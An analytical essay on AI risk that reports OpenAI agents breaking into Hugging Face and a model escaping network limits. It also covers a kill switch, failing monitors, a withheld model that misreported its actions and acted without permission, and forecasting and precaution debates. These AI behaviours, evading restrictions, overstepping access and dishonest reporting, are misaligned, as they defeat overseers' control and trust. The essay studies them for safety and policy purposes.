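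A wrong setting, like the missing bolts on the Boeing 737, is among the most foreseeable mistakes in engineering. The disclosure came at least three months after the earliest of the tests, whereas OpenAI's announcement came ten days after the first break-in at Hugging Face. Anadolu Agency also reported that a malicious software package from one model had run on 15 systems. A developer who withdraws such a package cannot undo what it has already done on other people's computers.

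### The September escape

On 20 September, another OpenAI research model found a gap in its internet restrictions during training and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI had spent much of August trying to prevent this kind of failure by tightening its networks and pausing some training.

This time its own monitor detected the problem and a person acknowledged the alert. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, the run did not stop automatically, and staff were unsure whether it should have. They shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, as IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

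In November OpenAI announced a central switch called Control Room. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that every research job needs permission from the switch before a model can produce output. If a person or a monitor withdraws permission, the model stops producing output within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, it refuses every request. Each research job in which a model acts as an agent also needs an approved safety case.

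Control Room needs no theory of the model and does not depend on the research job responding to an instruction to stop. It is a sensible remedy for September's failure. But CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that OpenAI has not published independent tests of it or said how often false alarms have stopped a job.

The 35 seconds also begin only once someone has decided to stop the job, and OpenAI's targets allow up to an hour before that for the alert and the review. In July, more than 50 agents found the main message board within a few hours of its first message. If "a few" means four, their number doubled about every 43 minutes and would have grown by a factor of 2.7 in an hour. At that rate, Åström's safety margin would allow a delay of about 20 minutes. The comparison is loose, because a complete shutdown is a stronger correction than the proportional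 one in his formula, but it suggests that the switch is fast enough and that the decision to use it now takes too long.

### The release that OpenAI cancelled

Later in September, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to a model it had begun releasing less than a month earlier. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained why in a Wall Street Journal interview, which thezvi quotes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. In internal tests, the new model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and had not done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools even when this might be unsafe.

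Developers have worried about both faults for years, but OpenAI evidently did not expect the new model to be worse than the old one, since it had planned a release. Its tests found the problem before the public could use the model. OpenAI intends to train the same base model again.

This is the best result the developers' methods produced in 2026. The model did badly on the tests, so it was apparently not hiding these faults. A model that recognised the tests and behaved well during them might have passed.

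### Did the process work?

People who favour trial and error can find a good deal of support in these events. An outsider discovered the July intrusion, but in September OpenAI's own monitor issued an alert and staff stopped the model within hours. OpenAI then withheld a model that did badly on its tests. It changed its network rules within weeks, whereas a national boiler code took almost a century. The company also published a detailed account of its mistakes, from which competitors can learn, as airlines learn from one another's accidents.

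Those who want a theory first can reply that OpenAI found out which defences would fail only after they had failed. The repairs after July did not reveal the gap that a model found in September. OpenAI has since concluded that it needs several independent layers of protection. But layers, like aircraft engines, can fail together if they share a weakness. The shared software server was such a weakness in July because it connected agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the internet.

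The agents' narrow aim also limited the damage. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Equally skilled agents with a more destructive aim would have had about two days inside the company's systems to do damage. Engineers were similarly lucky with the xenon at Hanford.

So the process worked when people could see a failure and were still able to respond, as its supporters claim. The record gives much less reason to expect that the next new kind of failure will be visible and leave people able to respond. Safety cases could provide better evidence if developers included forecasts of how a model would behave in specific untried situations, then published how often those forecasts were wrong.

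### If the reasoning becomes harder to read

OpenAI's current plan relies heavily on monitoring, which the company has found becomes harder as models become more capable. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported this on 1 December, in an article on a proposal by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, for shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. To pass the first limit, a developer would have to show that people can still monitor its models. Altman and Brockman add that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities far exceeded what people can understand.

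The finding matters because operators cannot correct violations they do not detect. If a monitor misses one in a hundred serious violations today and one in ten from a later model, ten times as many will go unnoticed, even if the later model misbehaves at the same rate. A switch that works in 35 seconds will not help with these, because nobody will have a reason to use it. OpenAI's claim that it would now catch the July agents a day early also depends on agents writing down what they are doing.

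OpenAI proposes to use perplexity, together with other tests, to decide when a model has reached a limit. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so a loss of 1.94 corresponds to a perplexity of about 7. Loss is the quantity that developers can forecast best, but a model's abilities depend only loosely on it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity misses gains from step-by-step reasoning and is hard to compare between laboratories. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the proposal leaves open where the first limit should lie and what a developer would have to do to pass it.

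Outside researchers have begun to examine whether monitoring can be trusted. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes agreements that OpenAI signed with four organisations on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people working inside the company for four months. They will assess whether training rewarded models for working against their developers, whether strong tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has occurred during internal use, and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

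OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Thezvi welcomes the agreements but thinks they fall short of Altman's September pledge to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. If Apollo finds that such reasoning would often go undetected, OpenAI will have to depend more on isolating its models, and that isolation failed in both July and September.

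## How far can the consequences of an unprecedented technology be forecast?

Developers have to set up isolation and monitoring for their next model before they know what it can do, so they depend on forecasts. People often confuse three kinds of forecast: what a system will be able to do, when it will be able to do it, and how it will affect the world.

Early forecasts about nuclear power were right about feasibility and timing but wrong about price. By 1950 physicists were sure that a reactor could generate electricity, and they expected power stations within a few years. Calder Hall in England began supplying the public grid in 1956. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, predicted electricity "too cheap to meter". Nuclear electricity never became that cheap, mainly because most of its cost lies in building the plant.

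### Popper's argument

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that nobody can scientifically predict the course of history, because it depends strongly on the growth of knowledge and "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". Anyone who could work out today what will be discovered in 2040 would already have made the discovery. A technology's consequences depend on later discoveries, such as defences against it and rivals to it, so they cannot be forecast completely.

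The argument is sound, but it still allows an engineer to forecast limits that no invention will break. A heat engine that takes in steam at 200°C and gives off heat at 30°C can turn at most 36 per cent of the heat into work (1 − 303/473, with temperatures in kelvins). Anyone who knew this in 1850 could have applied it to engines that nobody had yet imagined.

People can also forecast a trend without knowing which discoveries will sustain it. In 1965 the chemist Gordon Moore predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year for ten years. The number doubled about nine times in that decade, through inventions he could not have described. Scaling laws for AI rely on the same kind of regularity.

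Sometimes people can forecast even a consequence before the discovery that makes it possible. H. G. Wells described cities destroyed by atomic bombs in a novel of 1914, more than twenty years before chemists found that uranium nuclei could split. He got the mechanism wrong, imagining bombs that burned for days. But he knew that radioactive elements held enormous amounts of energy, and he asked what people would do if they could release it quickly. Popper accepted conditional forecasts like this, which state what will happen if certain conditions hold.

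### Forecasts that people react to

A published forecast can change what people do and become wrong as a result. Suppose experts publish a probability p of a serious accident, and people take more precautions the higher p is, so the true probability is 0.4 × (1 − p). If the experts publish 40 per cent, the true figure falls to 24 per cent. But if they publish 28.6 per cent, the true figure is also 28.6 per cent. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a forecast can allow for people's reaction in this way as long as the reaction is continuous, meaning a slight change in the forecast changes the outcome only slightly.

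Governments often react less smoothly. Suppose a technology carries a risk of 40 per cent if the government allows it and 5 per cent if it is banned, and the government bans it whenever the published risk is above 20 per cent. Any figure above 20 per cent leads to a ban and so proves too high. Any other figure proves too low because the government allows the technology, so no single public forecast can be right. Experts can still publish both conditional figures and be right about each.

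AI forecasters already make conditional forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that AI systems will probably be able to replace all of a company's human AI researchers in 2027, assuming that nobody deliberately slows development down by much. They also call for such a slowdown, which would make the forecast impossible to test because its assumption would no longer hold.

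### The first event of its kind

An insurer estimates the risk of a house fire from how many similar houses have burned. Forecasters call these similar cases a reference class, and the first event of its kind has none.

In Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, the philosopher Marcus Arvan argues that researchers can never know whether a language model has learned to tell the truth or to tell the truth only until it gains power. No language model has ever had power over humanity, so no safety test has covered that situation, and both kinds of model would have given the same answers in every test so far.

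If this argument applied to all evidence, it would also undermine predictions that nobody doubts. All past experience of bread is equally consistent with bread that nourishes people until 2030 and poisons them afterwards, but nobody worries about this because nobody knows of a reason why bread should change. The argument is stronger for AI because there is a possible reason for change. A system that wanted power would do better to wait until it could get it. The missing reference class therefore matters most where a known mechanism could make the new case different, and people need some theory to judge whether it will.

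*Taming the Fire of Intelligence*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that forecasters can't avoid the problem by relying on the system's goals. If the essay is right, a goal is either a summary of how the system tends to behave or something it learned in training, which people can discover only by running the system or predicting its behaviour some other way. Goals written directly into the system would be easier to know, but today's models have none. A forecaster who claims to know a model's goals is therefore already predicting its behaviour.

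Forecasters can still use several methods when an event has no precedent. They can look for a limit on its effects, as physicists did when they calculated that an atomic bomb would not ignite the atmosphere. They can divide the event into steps that do have precedents. They can also compare it with a reference class of past events, though the choice of class may determine the forecast. If AI belongs with electricity and computers, its effects will take decades to spread, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, but the precedents are much worse if it belongs with the arrival of a more capable species.

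### How well have long-range forecasts done?

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost two decades collecting tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics. The experts typically gave the probabilities that something, such as a country's growth, would rise, fall or stay much the same, and Tetlock scored these against what happened. On average they did little better than someone who gave every answer the same probability, and worse than simple rules that extended recent trends. About 15 per cent of the events they had called impossible happened. Their accuracy approached chance when they forecast about five years ahead.

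Tetlock later found forecasters who did much better, whom he called superforecasters, in a tournament that American intelligence agencies sponsored from 2011 to 2015. But most of the tournament's questions were settled within a year. He and other colleagues have also scored forecasts that experts made in 1988 and 1997 for up to 25 years ahead. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would move. Long-range forecasting is therefore not always hopeless, at least for things that change slowly.

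Technology forecasts have a similar record. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred technical innovations that they considered very likely before 2000, including two-way pocket phones and artificial moons to light up the night. Richard Albright reported in 2002 that, according to a panel of judges, fewer than half of the innovations had arrived in time. The figure was about 80 per cent in computing and communications, and Albright thought this was because those forecasts relied on long, steady trends in components.

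Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) compared a larger collection of technology forecasts in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen at all, and quantitative methods were best at predicting when. Forecasts with shorter horizons were more accurate. Some events came earlier than forecast and others later, so always expecting delay would not have corrected the timing errors.

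Such scores mostly measure how well forecasters predicted whether a device would exist. Kahn and Wiener deserve credit for predicting the pocket phone, but they would get the point whether or not they foresaw how it would affect newspapers, taxis or teenagers' sleep.

### A measured trend and its ceiling

The best-known trend in AI ability is METR's time horizon. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* explains how METR calculates it. Researchers record how long people take to complete various tasks, then estimate how a model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. The model's 50 per cent horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Its 80 per cent horizon is calculated the same way and is shorter.

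In *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, METR estimated that the 50 per cent horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019 (a 3.6-fold increase per year), but every 89 days since 2024 (17-fold per year). Other estimates of the recent trend are lower. *metr time horizons now 10x year*, a post on LessWrong, put growth at about tenfold a year and forecast that it would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of computing budgets. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, estimated a doubling time of 4 to 4.5 months, or six- to eightfold growth a year.

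These differences greatly change the forecast dates. Early in 2026 the best 80 per cent horizon was about four hours. Reaching a working year, about 2,000 hours, would take nine more doublings. That would take a little over two years at 89 days per doubling, and nearly five at 196 days. As thezvi's *Quickly, There’s No Time* puts it, small changes in how fast an exponential accelerates can become "dramatic differences" in when things happen.

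METR's measurements have also reached their limit. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks, and its estimate for Claude Mythos Preview was "at least" 16 hours. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were reporting in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most useful for AI research were getting harder to measure as they improved. Fermi, by contrast, could track his pile to critical size because his foil kept giving readings.

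Extrapolating the benchmark may be of little use if the benchmark differs from real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam uses internal company figures to estimate that agents succeed 80 per cent of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 to 41 times as long. METR chooses tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, and it times people with general skills, although someone who knows the project may be up to ten times faster.

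But the size of the gap depends on the required success rate. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents completed 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. So the length of task that OpenAI's agents can complete falls roughly tenfold, from hours to 16 minutes, when the required success rate rises from about half to 80 per cent. For Claude Mythos Preview on METR's tasks, it fell from at least 16 hours to four. Real work apparently contains many short tasks that agents fail for reasons unrelated to length. A single number for ability doesn't show how much success varies with the kind of task. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

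### AI forecasts that people have checked

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and specialists to predict, among other things, AI's scores on several tests. It checked their answers in 2025. On average, the superforecasters had given an AI system a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the AI specialists had given it 8.6 per cent. Systems from two companies reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups had also considered the actual results on three other tests unlikely. In 2026 the institute wrote that, judging by recent benchmark results, the median expert on its current panel still seemed to be substantially underestimating progress.

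The same check found no clear relation between people's accuracy on these short-term questions and their beliefs about the risk of human extinction. So a good record on benchmarks is not a basis for deciding whose forecasts of consequences to trust.

*AI 2027* errs in the opposite direction on some measures, predicting faster progress than occurred. The scenario, published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, describes month by month how AI systems take over AI research and become far more capable than people by the end of 2027. In February 2026 the project graded its own predictions for 2025 and found that measured progress had gone at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, although most of the qualitative predictions were on track. The project reported this error itself, though forecasters may be generous when they grade their own work.

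Nine months later the evidence had changed. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes an 11-week METR investigation, which found that scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or 1.7, which put the real world five months ahead of the scenario. Yet Naam calculates that the same scenario overestimates the length of real tasks that AI can do by more than a hundredfold. A scenario can therefore underestimate one quantity while greatly overestimating another, even when the two were expected to rise together.

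The speed-up surprised the forecasters too. Less than three months earlier, its probability was below 4 per cent under even their most aggressive model. Either the model was badly wrong or METR's estimate is too high. METR would not be surprised if the true acceleration were a factor of anywhere from 1.3 to 3. At 1.3, AI would account for a factor of only about 1.24. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration, though METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause.

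The project's forecast dates have moved back and forth by years. When the scenario came out, Kokotajlo still considered 2027 the most likely year for the explosion in AI ability, but Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* reported that his median, the date he thought equally likely to be too early or too late, had moved to 2028. In December, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the previous model had. Three months after that, Kokotajlo moved his median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and in November the group settled on 2027 for automated research.

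Forecasts should change when new evidence arrives, but part of the change in April came from a judgement about what the milestone requires. Kokotajlo had thought that AI would need an 80 per cent horizon of three years to replace a company's programmers, and he reduced this to one year because a new model had impressed him. With a doubling time of four months, that alone makes the forecast date more than six months earlier. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to automated coding, or whether any finite one does.

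### From ability to consequence

Forecasting a technology's consequences requires a step beyond forecasting its capabilities, and that step is often the weakest. Early in 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity about human-caused epidemics, whether accidental or deliberate. Their median estimate of the yearly chance of one that kills more than 100,000 people was 0.3 per cent. They estimated that this would rise to 1.5 per cent if an AI system matched a team of top virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. Most of the experts did not expect this before 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model did it that spring. Most were therefore wrong about the date, but it is much harder to check whether they were right about the risk.

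In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models help novices with laboratory work. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models. The participants attempted tasks that together resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic code. Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five (6.6 per cent) in the internet-only group.

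The trial is good evidence that models with high scores on biology tests did not turn novices into competent virologists, but weaker evidence that the models gave no help. So few people finished that the difference would not have been statistically significant even if the AI group had had twice as many successes as the other group. The AI group did better on four of the five separate tasks, and a combined analysis estimated the improvement at a factor of about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Models have also become much more capable since the trial in the summer of 2025.

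Software shows a similar gap on a larger scale. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, and downloads did not rise to match, according to a September 2026 article from MIT Sloan. This could happen if writing code takes 36 per cent of the work on a release and becomes 2.8 times as fast, while testing, design and agreement on what to build take as long as before. The total work would fall to 0.64 + 0.36/2.8, or 77 per cent of what it was, so programmers could release 30 per cent more. Even if writing code took no time, releases would rise by only 56 per cent, unless AI also changed the rest of the work.

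### The intelligence explosion

AI research is an unusual case because AI that can do it could produce AI that does it better. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (September 2026) is by Chan, Winter and colleagues, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. It defines an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less. AI systems would do more and more of the research and produce better AI systems, which would do the research faster still. If these systems matched expert researchers at today's running costs, one leading company's computers could support the equivalent of millions of top researchers.

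Chan and colleagues list four things that could slow the loop: good ideas get harder to find, experiments need computers and data, some tasks are hard to automate, and some processes take time, such as training runs of three months or more. Progress accelerates only if a number r, which corresponds to λ/β in Google DeepMind's model, is above 1. Historical data from three areas of AI research give central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. If r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, it would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

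The paper acknowledges that this proves little. The estimates of r come from limited data. The evidence on computing power is mixed, and an explosion through software alone looks impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. There are almost no measurements for hard-to-automate tasks. Some extrapolations, which the paper calls tentative, suggest that AI will be able to carry out research projects lasting months by mid-2028.

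Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers METR's findings strong evidence that full automation of AI research is close, but only moderate evidence that an explosion would follow. A twofold speed-up without a serious shortage of computers rules out the view that extra research labour achieves almost nothing without more computers, but it does not rule out a shortage later.

Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) examines the conditions for an intelligence explosion without giving a date. He finds that growth towards infinity in a finite time is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest, and that much depends on how long each cycle of the feedback loop takes. If ability first doubles in a year and each later doubling takes a fifth less time, a three-month minimum would take effect after seven doublings, and ability would then grow 16-fold a year.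 That would still be extremely fast, but people could plan for it, which they could not do for infinite growth.

Chan and colleagues are least sure about the effects on the world. They fear that dangers would arrive faster than society could adapt, that people would lose control of AI systems, and that whoever led the race could escape the usual checks on power. They also say that even very capable systems might change things slowly, because experiments, supply chains and regulation all take time. Their most useful forecast is about which effects would come first. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but whenever that happens, viruses would spread by themselves, while people would have to manufacture vaccines and give them out one dose at a time.

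Some recent forecasts are much bolder. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, now a member of OpenAI's board, who sees "a reasonable chance" of a disaster with very many deaths, or the overthrow of the government, within six months. Most people who worry about such risks think they are years away. Because Christiano's forecast doesn't include a numerical probability, nobody will be able to score it if neither event happens in that time.

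Outsiders also have trouble checking the evidence behind the new dates. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the investigators found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Lifland and colleagues nevertheless name the report as the biggest single reason for moving their forecast to 2027.

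## How should people decide when they cannot predict?

Forecasts of what AI will do to the world are too uncertain to show which next step is safe. David Collingridge, a British researcher on technology policy, thought most new technologies put people in this position. *The social control of technology* (Collingridge, 1980) describes what people now call the dilemma of control. While a technology is young, people can change it easily, but they don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, factories, jobs and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

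### Choices that are cheap to correct

Collingridge did not expect better forecasting to solve this problem. He advised people to prefer decisions whose mistakes they could detect soon and correct at little cost. Genus and Stirling (2018) explain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that he called the cost of correcting a mistaken decision its "control cost". If nobody could estimate this cost beforehand, he preferred options with low fixed costs, because people lose less by abandoning them.

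One of Collingridge's cases was electricity. Planners forecast demand generously because they feared shortages more than idle power stations, and they built large stations to meet the forecast. Consumers used more electricity because it was plentiful, so the forecast seemed to come true. Collingridge called this the hedging circle. It made another large station look like a safer choice than small generators or energy saving.

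An invented example shows what the planners missed. Suppose one large station costs £1,000 million, while ten small ones with the same total output cost £130 million each. If demand grows as forecast, the large station saves £300 million. If the country turns out to need only three small stations, planners who build them one at a time spend £390 million, saving £610 million compared with the large station. The small stations are therefore cheaper on average if the forecast has more than a one in three chance of being wrong in this way.

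Collingridge's warning signs were long lead times, large units, high capital costs and dependence on special infrastructure. He found them in nuclear power, prefabricated tower blocks, large irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle. The largest AI training runs have most of them. But how hard a model is to control also depends on how its developer releases it, since nobody can recall weights that other people have downloaded.

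Genus and Stirling report the criticism that Collingridge separated technology too sharply from the society that shapes it. They add that he never explained how to decide who is affected by a technology, or how those people could get a hearing against powerful companies. This gap is serious because people must recognise an error before they can correct it. Collingridge did see part of this problem in the case of leaded petrol. In the 1930s one scientist, Robert Kehoe, so dominated research on lead in the environment that his mistaken threshold for safe exposure became the accepted one. Oil companies could have made petrol without lead, but for decades the people in charge did not think they had made a mistake.

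Collingridge's advice is also little help when a decision has to be all or nothing. He answered that people should avoid decisions they cannot take in small steps.

### Trial and error or precaution

The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky was more willing to take risks. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), he contrasted anticipation, which means preventing predicted dangers, with resilience, the capacity to recover from unpredicted ones. He thought resilience was usually the better strategy because people can imagine far more dangers than will ever occur, and resources used to guard against one are unavailable for the rest. If people forbid every trial until someone has proved it harmless, they also can't learn from its errors.

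Wildavsky thought wealth itself made people safer, because they could afford better food, housing and medical care. *Risks in the Modern World*, from CEI, an American group that campaigns against regulation, gives the test he drew from this, which is that a safety rule should save more people than die because of its cost. He did not change his mind after the accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in 1979. In *Trial Without Error*, a letter written days later, Wildavsky (1979) argued that mistakes and accidents are a normal part of life.

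Supporters of the precautionary principle put the burden of proof on those who would delay safeguards. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures to prevent it. Some campaigners go further and want developers to prove that a product is harmless before they sell it. The usual objection is that this stronger rule can forbid every option, since patients may be harmed by a new drug or by its being withheld.

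The philosopher Rupert Read avoids this objection by narrowing the principle. In *How to think responsibly about the climate crisis, via precautionary reasoning*, he defends precaution for threats "whose downside could be indefinitely bad" and argues that in such cases people often need to act without waiting for scientific confidence.

The size of the worst loss matters because people repeat their gambles. Suppose a company runs 100 trials, each with a 1 per cent chance of costing it a tenth of its wealth. It should expect one such loss, and can use what it learns from that loss in later trials. If each trial instead has a 1 per cent chance of costing it everything, the company has a 63 per cent chance of going bankrupt during the 100 trials, and would then have no later trials in which to use what it learned.

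Wildavsky accepted an exception of this kind. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) wrote that if the slightest error could spread through a whole system and cause catastrophe, people would have to anticipate the "difficulties from which we could not recover". So Wildavsky and Read disagree less about the principle than about how many technologies pose this risk.

Trial and error suits harms like boiler explosions, which are local, obvious and open to investigation. Precaution suits an engineered virus, which spreads by itself and can't be recalled. It also suits slow poisons like lead, whose damage is easy to miss. The hardest case is a harm that people can neither foresee nor recover from. They can't target that specific harm, but they can still limit what the technology can reach, start with a smaller version, or wait until they know more.

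### What is waiting worth?

Economists have worked out when it is worth waiting. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered wilderness that a developer wants to build on. The developer can still build next year, but nobody can restore the wilderness afterwards. If people may later learn how valuable the wilderness is, leaving it alone for now has an extra value that an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits misses. The OECD defines this "quasi-option value" as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only if there is uncertainty, an irreversible step and a chance to learn.

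Suppose, as an invented example, that releasing an AI system brings a gain of 10 with probability 0.95 and a loss of 100 otherwise. Releasing it now is worth

0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5.

Waiting reduces the value of the outcome by 1. If the developers learn in the meantime whether the system is safe, they will release it only if it is, and waiting is worth 0.95 × 10 − 1, or 8.5. If they learn nothing and release the system anyway, waiting is worth 4.5 − 1, or 3.5. In this example, waiting helps only because of what the developers learn.

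Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes two quantities that people often confuse. The value of learning, given that the developers wait, is 8.5 − 3.5, or 5. The net value of waiting is 8.5 − 4.5, or 4, because the delay itself reduces their payoff by 1.

Real tests are rarely conclusive. If a test during the delay would detect a share q of the dangerous systems and never reject a safe one, waiting is worth 3.5 + 5q. That is more than 4.5 only if the test catches more than 20 per cent of the dangerous systems. If false alarms also lead the developers to cancel a tenth of the safe systems, they lose 0.95 on average, and the test has to catch more than 39 per cent.

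Waiting is also pointless if the developers can correct a bad release with little loss. If they could withdraw a dangerous system after losing only 5, releasing it at once would be worth 9.25, more than waiting for perfect information. People should therefore try reversible things quickly and wait only before doing irreversible ones, which is consistent with both Collingridge's advice and Arrow and Fisher's.

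A rival can make the knowledge worthless. Suppose another company is certain to release an equally dangerous system during the delay, and everyone suffers the loss of 100 no matter which company causes it. The company that waits then gets 9.5 − 5 − 1, or 3.5, the same as if it had learned nothing.

### Choices that hold up under many assumptions

The 5 per cent risk in the example was made up, and nobody has a reliable figure for a real AI system. In robust decision making, a method that Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at the RAND Corporation, analysts calculate how a proposed plan would turn out under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions, rather than trying to agree on one best estimate. They look for the combinations in which the plan does badly, change it to deal with those, and test it again. They want a plan that does acceptably in most of the futures they can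 model, even if another plan would do better in the most likely one.

RAND analysts used the method with a water agency east of Los Angeles. They found that the agency's plan did badly mainly if the climate became much drier, imported supplies shrank and less rain soaked into the ground. The agency did not need to know how likely this combination was to see that it should save more water early, monitor those conditions and prepare further measures.

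The release example gives the following results for three different estimates of the risk.

| Choice | Risk of 0.1% | Risk of 5% | Risk of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 9.9 | 4.5 | −45 |
| Wait, learn which case holds, release only if safe | 9.0 | 8.5 | 4.0 |
| Wait, learn nothing, release anyway | 8.9 | 3.5 | −46 |
| Never release | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Waiting for a reliable answer does well in every column and is the best choice for any risk between 1 and 90 per cent. People who disagree greatly about the danger could therefore still agree to wait, but only if they also agree that the wait will produce a reliable answer. Waiting without learning is worse than immediate release in all three columns.

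In robust decision making, analysts choose which assumptions to vary, and they can't vary one they haven't thought of. The designers of the Castle Bravo bomb could have tested a thousand values for the reactions they knew about without finding the reaction they had left out. Someone also has to decide which results are acceptable. If only the worst case counts and waiting would reveal nothing, the best choice in the table is never to release anything, but that rule would also have kept ether out of hospitals.

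### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, 1,134 employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,300 eventually signed it. The signatories include Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, according to Fortune (2026).

Employees of frontier AI labs wrote in an open letter that their companies could be close to automating AI research, and that it was hard to predict how much this would speed up progress (thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). They did not ask anyone to slow down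 yet, but said that society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026).

This is a request for an option in Arrow and Fisher's sense. Governments would need ways to verify a slowdown before they could agree on one. These take time to build, so governments would have to start before knowing whether they will need them. Building them would cost little compared with an actual slowdown. The Institute for Progress (IFP) in Washington used the same reasoning when it recommended creating "option value" for international cooperation. It wants the United States to use its talks with China to write guidelines for sudden growth in AI abilities and to prepare methods of verification.

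Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains why the companies want government help. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by pressing on, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that everyone held back. Collingridge also listed competition as one of the things that stop people correcting a technology. OpenAI's Sam Altman said on a podcast that companies might have to slow down to allow "enough time for society to harden around some of these new capability levels". His reason differs slightly from Arrow and Fisher's, because if banks and hospitals repair their software during a delay, a dangerous model will do less damage even if nobody has learned anything about the model, though they do have to learn where their own weaknesses are.

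### What Amodei would do with the time

In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and called for an immediate slowdown. He wanted this because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, and because a more capable group of agents, as badly aligned as the ones that attacked Hugging Face, could do catastrophic damage. He thought such a group might be able to take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian states.

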